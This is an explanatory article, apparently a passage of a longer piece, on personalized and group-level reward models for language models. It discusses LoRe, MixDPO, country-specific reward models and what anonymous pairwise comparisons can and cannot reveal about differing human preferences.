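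Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the experiments on the other two data sets. The PersonalLLM users suit LoRe unusually well, because each one is a mixture of ten existing reward models with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. LoRe's success there shows that it can recover preferences of this form, but not that real people have them. The Reddit annotators were real, but there were only 40 of them, half known and half new. When each known user supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, LoRe's lead fell from 5 points to 3 for known users and from 6.2 points to 2.4 for new users. Part of the original lead may therefore be due to a shared model having too little data.

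### Fifteen questions for a new user

Shenfeld and colleagues compute the scores with a neural network, use six or eight directions, and add an L2 penalty on each user's weights. Without this penalty, the results varied more between training runs. Their method also asks each new user to compare the pairs of answers that would most reduce the uncertainty about that user's weights, and 15 of these comparisons were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

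PRISM's participants rarely judged the same answers, so the experiment could not use their comparisons. Instead, GPT-4o played the participants, based on profiles they had written, and provided 50 simulated judgments for each pair. With fewer than ten judgments from a new user, the low-rank model predicted preferences clearly better than a single shared model. A language model guided by it beat its own unpersonalized answers 77% of the time after five judgments from the user and 80% after ten. Answers guided by instructions that the participants had written for a chatbot won only 62% of the time. These figures measure agreement with a language model's impression of each participant, which may be more consistent than the participant.

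The study also tested personalization with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to set their weights and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalized one. Volunteers chose the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. Some nearly always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent.

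The comparison does not isolate the benefit of personal weights. The system produced many revisions of the ordinary answer and selected the one with the highest reward for the volunteer. A revision selected by the average volunteer's weights might also have beaten the ordinary answer, but the study did not test this.

### Separating what users share from what they don't

Eldagla and colleagues built this control into the reward model. Each user's weights are the sum of a part common to the whole population and a personal deviation:

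weights of user u = shared weights + deviation of user u

One L2 penalty limits the size of the shared reward, and a second pulls each user's reward towards the shared one, much as hierarchical Bayes pulled the yogurt shoppers towards the average. Setting every user's deviation from the shared reward to zero leaves a single utility function, so the drop in accuracy measures what personalization contributes.

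The experiment used 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, a data set with 15,000 participants in five countries. These users had made a median of 225 usable comparisons. The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out comparisons correctly, LoRe 61% and the penalized model 67%. LoRe had memorized its training data, predicting 99.5% of those comparisons correctly, compared with 72.5% for the penalized model. With one direction, LoRe nearly matched the existing reward model, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell as the number of directions grew. The penalized model stayed 3 points ahead of the existing model with anywhere from 1 to 20 directions, so the penalty prevented extra directions from reducing accuracy.

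Setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations didn't help even when the researchers removed the penalty, so the penalty wasn't the cause. There was also no gain for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. The result was the same on PRISM, which has far fewer comparisons per user.

For new users, estimating personal weights was no better than using the shared ones, and it was slightly worse when there were few answers to learn from:

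| Comparisons from the new user | Shared weights | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Knowing who the person was helped much more with the yogurt purchases, probably because shoppers chose among the same four brands each time, whereas each comparison of chatbot answers usually involves a new question.

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could find personal tastes at all. They simulated 60 users who judged the same answers by different criteria. A single utility function predicted 52% of their choices, and a separate function for each user predicted 91%. They also modified the real PRISM data by adding an artificial feature that half the users liked and half disliked. With only 15 comparisons per user, personal rewards predicted 88% of choices correctly and a shared reward predicted 57%.

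These checks show that the method detects strong disagreement, but it could still miss weaker disagreement. The artificial taste shifted the 4,096 numbers in a single direction, by half the typical difference between two real answers. The 60 simulated users were also an easier test than their number suggests. A model with a single direction predicted 89% of their choices, so they must have differed mostly along one line. Finally, the 4,096 numbers came from a network trained to produce one score for everyone, and that network may have discarded some features that people disagree about.

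LoRe's rule against negative weights also caused a problem with the simulated users. With one direction, LoRe scored 51%, close to chance, because it could not represent a user who dislikes what another user likes. With two directions, it could learn one for each side, and it scored 89%. Similarly, the two opposed camps described earlier need only one direction if their weights can be +2 and −2, but two if weights cannot be negative.

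### Varying only the strength of preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring the mixed logit into direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. In DPO, the predicted probability that a rater prefers one response is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × gap))

The gap measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of that response than of the other one. The strength s is a fixed number, 0.1 in this study. MixDPO replaces it with a distribution of positive strengths, either log-normal or gamma, and averages the probability over that distribution. Training fits the distribution and the language model together.

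Suppose the gap is 10, and half the comparisons have a strength of 0.05 and the other half 0.35. The preference probabilities are 62% and 97%, which average 80%. Using the average strength of 0.2 for every comparison would give 88%. For any single pair, a fixed strength with a smaller gap would also give 80%, but MixDPO can distinguish a mild majority from a mixture of strong and weak preferences if the pattern across many comparisons is informative enough.

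Everything else in the model is the same for all raters. Since strengths are always positive, every rater in the model leans towards the same response in each pair, and raters differ only in how consistently they choose it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model disagreement about how strongly people respond to quality, but not about what quality is. In the terms of the pizza surveys, MixDPO is a scale logit. If two camps of equal size had opposite preferences, it would estimate a gap of zero, as a single utility function does.

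The formula also averages over strengths separately for each comparison, without linking answers from the same rater. A wide distribution could therefore mean that raters differ, that some questions are harder than others, or that some answers are careless. Imai and colleagues found that the estimated distribution stayed wider on PRISM and Community Alignment than on Anthropic HH, an older data set about helpfulness and harmlessness. They interpret the width as a measure of how much preferences vary in each data set, but the method cannot show that the variation comes from differences between people.

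The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| Data and base model | Fixed strength (DPO) | Log-normal strengths | Gamma strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
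| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Only Pythia shows statistically significant gains, with both versions on PRISM and with the gamma version on Community Alignment. The gamma version's losses of 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH are also significant. Some of these changes may have little to do with varied preferences, because s is also the strength of the KL penalty in DPO. Estimating its distribution therefore changes how far the language model can move from the reference policy.

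In a separate test using human judgments, Llama trained with ordinary DPO tended to favour the human-preferred response by a smaller margin for education groups with few raters. The overall average hid this because large groups dominate it. On PRISM, MixDPO increased Pythia's average margin in every demographic group tested, though the model may still rank as many pairs wrongly as before.

### Reward models for seven countries

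A developer can fit a model to each group, instead of one model for everybody or one for each person. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* for PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a global reward model and trained a copy on each country's comparisons.

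The method changes the training data in two ways. First, it filters out most comparisons in which the country's raters agree with the global model, so that training concentrates on the country's distinctive preferences. Second, it gives less weight to comparisons in which they strongly disagree. If the global model scores the answer the raters rejected 1 point higher than the one they chose, the comparison gets 37% of its normal weight. If the gap is 3 points, it gets 5%. Like a penalty, this weighting pulls the country's model towards the majority.

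The table shows results for the smaller of two global models, averaged over the seven countries. Oh and colleagues report accuracy on all held-out pairs and on the pairs where the country's raters disagree with the global model, which make up about 41% of the total. The last column follows from these two accuracies and the global model's accuracy.

| Training | All pairs | Raters disagree with global model | Raters agree with it |
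|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 36% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

Compared with ordinary training, weighting alone cut accuracy on distinctive preferences by a third, while overall accuracy fell by just one point. This is direct evidence that a pull towards the majority can reduce accuracy much more on the questions where a group differs than the average suggests. The filter alone produced a model that did better than chance where the country disagreed with the global model and worse than chance where they agreed, so it had partly learned to predict the opposite of the global model.

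Oh and colleagues regard the lower accuracy on distinctive preferences as partly desirable, because strong disagreement with the global model can also come from rating errors or a preference for harmful answers. The data do not show how much of the disagreement has these causes. The tuned combination beat ordinary training by 1.3 points overall. But with a larger and more accurate global model, ordinary training improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, and the best version of the new method improved it by 0.5.

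The samples are also small. The researchers included countries with more than 20 participants and reserved 15% of the participants for testing, so a country's test set could contain only three or four people. They also warn that a country is not a single culture, and that a national reward model can obscure the preferences of minorities just as a global model obscures those of a country.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

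All the low-rank methods above require information about which comparisons came from the same person. Many preference data sets lack this information, and without it no improvement in the fitting can recover the types of people behind the data.

Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six rankings are equally common. People in both populations split evenly on every pair, so anonymous comparisons look the same. But if each person names a favourite among the three, the first population never picks B and the second picks it a third of the time. The difference matters to a developer choosing one answer for everyone, because B is a compromise in the first population but no different from A or C in the second.

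Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved the general result that pairwise comparisons do not identify the hidden preferences in a population when each person makes a limited number of comparisons, even if the number of people is unlimited. Under the assumptions of their model, rankings of three or more responses do identify these preferences, even if the rankings are incomplete.

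Knowing who made each comparison helps but may not be enough. In the earlier example, half the people choose an option 90% of the time and half choose it 10% of the time, so 82% make the same choice twice. The results would be identical if 32% always chose the option, 32% never did, and 36% were indifferent. Two choices per person determine only the average and variance of people's choice probabilities, which are the same in both populations.

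When the data do contain enough information, an analyst can fit a mixture of types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer the types and train a language model for each. These methods first estimate, from each rater's comparisons, the probability that the rater belongs to each type. They then train each type's model on all the comparisons, giving more weight to raters who are more likely to belong to that type, and repeat both steps. They are as simple as a latent class model, and they also require the analyst to choose the number of types.

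*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers raters who must pick one of two responses even when they find them equally good or impossible to compare. The paper proves that anonymous two-way choices cannot distinguish these raters from two groups with firm opposing views. Letting raters answer "neither" would help, though some would also use that answer to save effort.

### Small gains on average

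Personal reward models did not improve predictions on Community Alignment or PRISM once the shared part was well fitted, which is the strongest evidence against them. In the same experiments, fitting the shared reward to the population raised accuracy by 3 points, even for users whose answers were not used in the fitting. A developer could reasonably conclude that improving the data for one shared model would be more worthwhile.

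But average accuracy can hide gains for a minority as easily as losses. Suppose a tenth of users disagree with everyone else on one pair in twenty, and personal weights raise accuracy on those users' comparisons for these pairs from 25% to 75%. This large gain for them would raise overall accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points, which is close to the variation between training runs in the Community Alignment experiment. Eldagla and colleagues say that their result concerns what the method can recover from these data, and does not show that individual preferences are absent.

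### Rare tastes and the number of directions

Low rank also favours common tastes over rare ones. Suppose 1% of users give one attribute a weight of 3 and the rest give it 0, while half of all users give a second attribute a weight of +0.5 and the other half give it −0.5. The first attribute contributes 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 to the average squared weight and the second contributes 0.25. If the attributes vary equally and independently, a least-squares fit with room for one more direction will capture the disagreement over the second attribute.

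A new user with the rare taste can't correct this by answering more questions, because the model has no direction that represents it. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues may even make the omission harder to notice, because it selects questions that are informative about the directions the model already has. They suggest that something similar happened to their nearly indifferent volunteers, whose tastes may not have been covered by the small set of attributes used to train the model.

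More directions would help represent rarer tastes but require more data. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six directions on the simulated PRISM judgments. A penalty can avoid this trade-off, since it let Eldagla and colleagues use 20 directions without losing accuracy. But penalizing each user's deviation also affects unusual users most, and neither study reports accuracy for people with rare tastes.

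### Whose reward a shared system should follow

Separate rewards for each user are enough for a personal assistant that can answer each user differently, but they do not determine what a system should do when everyone gets the same answer, as with a public information service or a model's default behaviour.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single policy should maximize the average reward across types of user. It confirms that DPO on pooled comparisons follows the Borda count instead, and that the average cannot be learned from anonymous data. Even a little information about the annotators helps, and complete feedback from every type makes it possible to learn the best policy. However, the paper proves that no direct training loss can do so consistently while using the data efficiently.

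Averaging people's utilities requires a common scale, but the logit measures each person's utility relative to the noise in their own choices. If a careful rater's choices imply a gap of 4 in favour of A, and a hurried rater's imply a gap of 1 in favour of B, the average favours A by 1.5. Yet the hurried rater may care just as much about the outcome and make more mistakes. LoRe limits such differences by assuming that each user's weights add up to 1.

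Developers therefore still have to decide how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, but separate reward models at least let them see the conflict before they decide.
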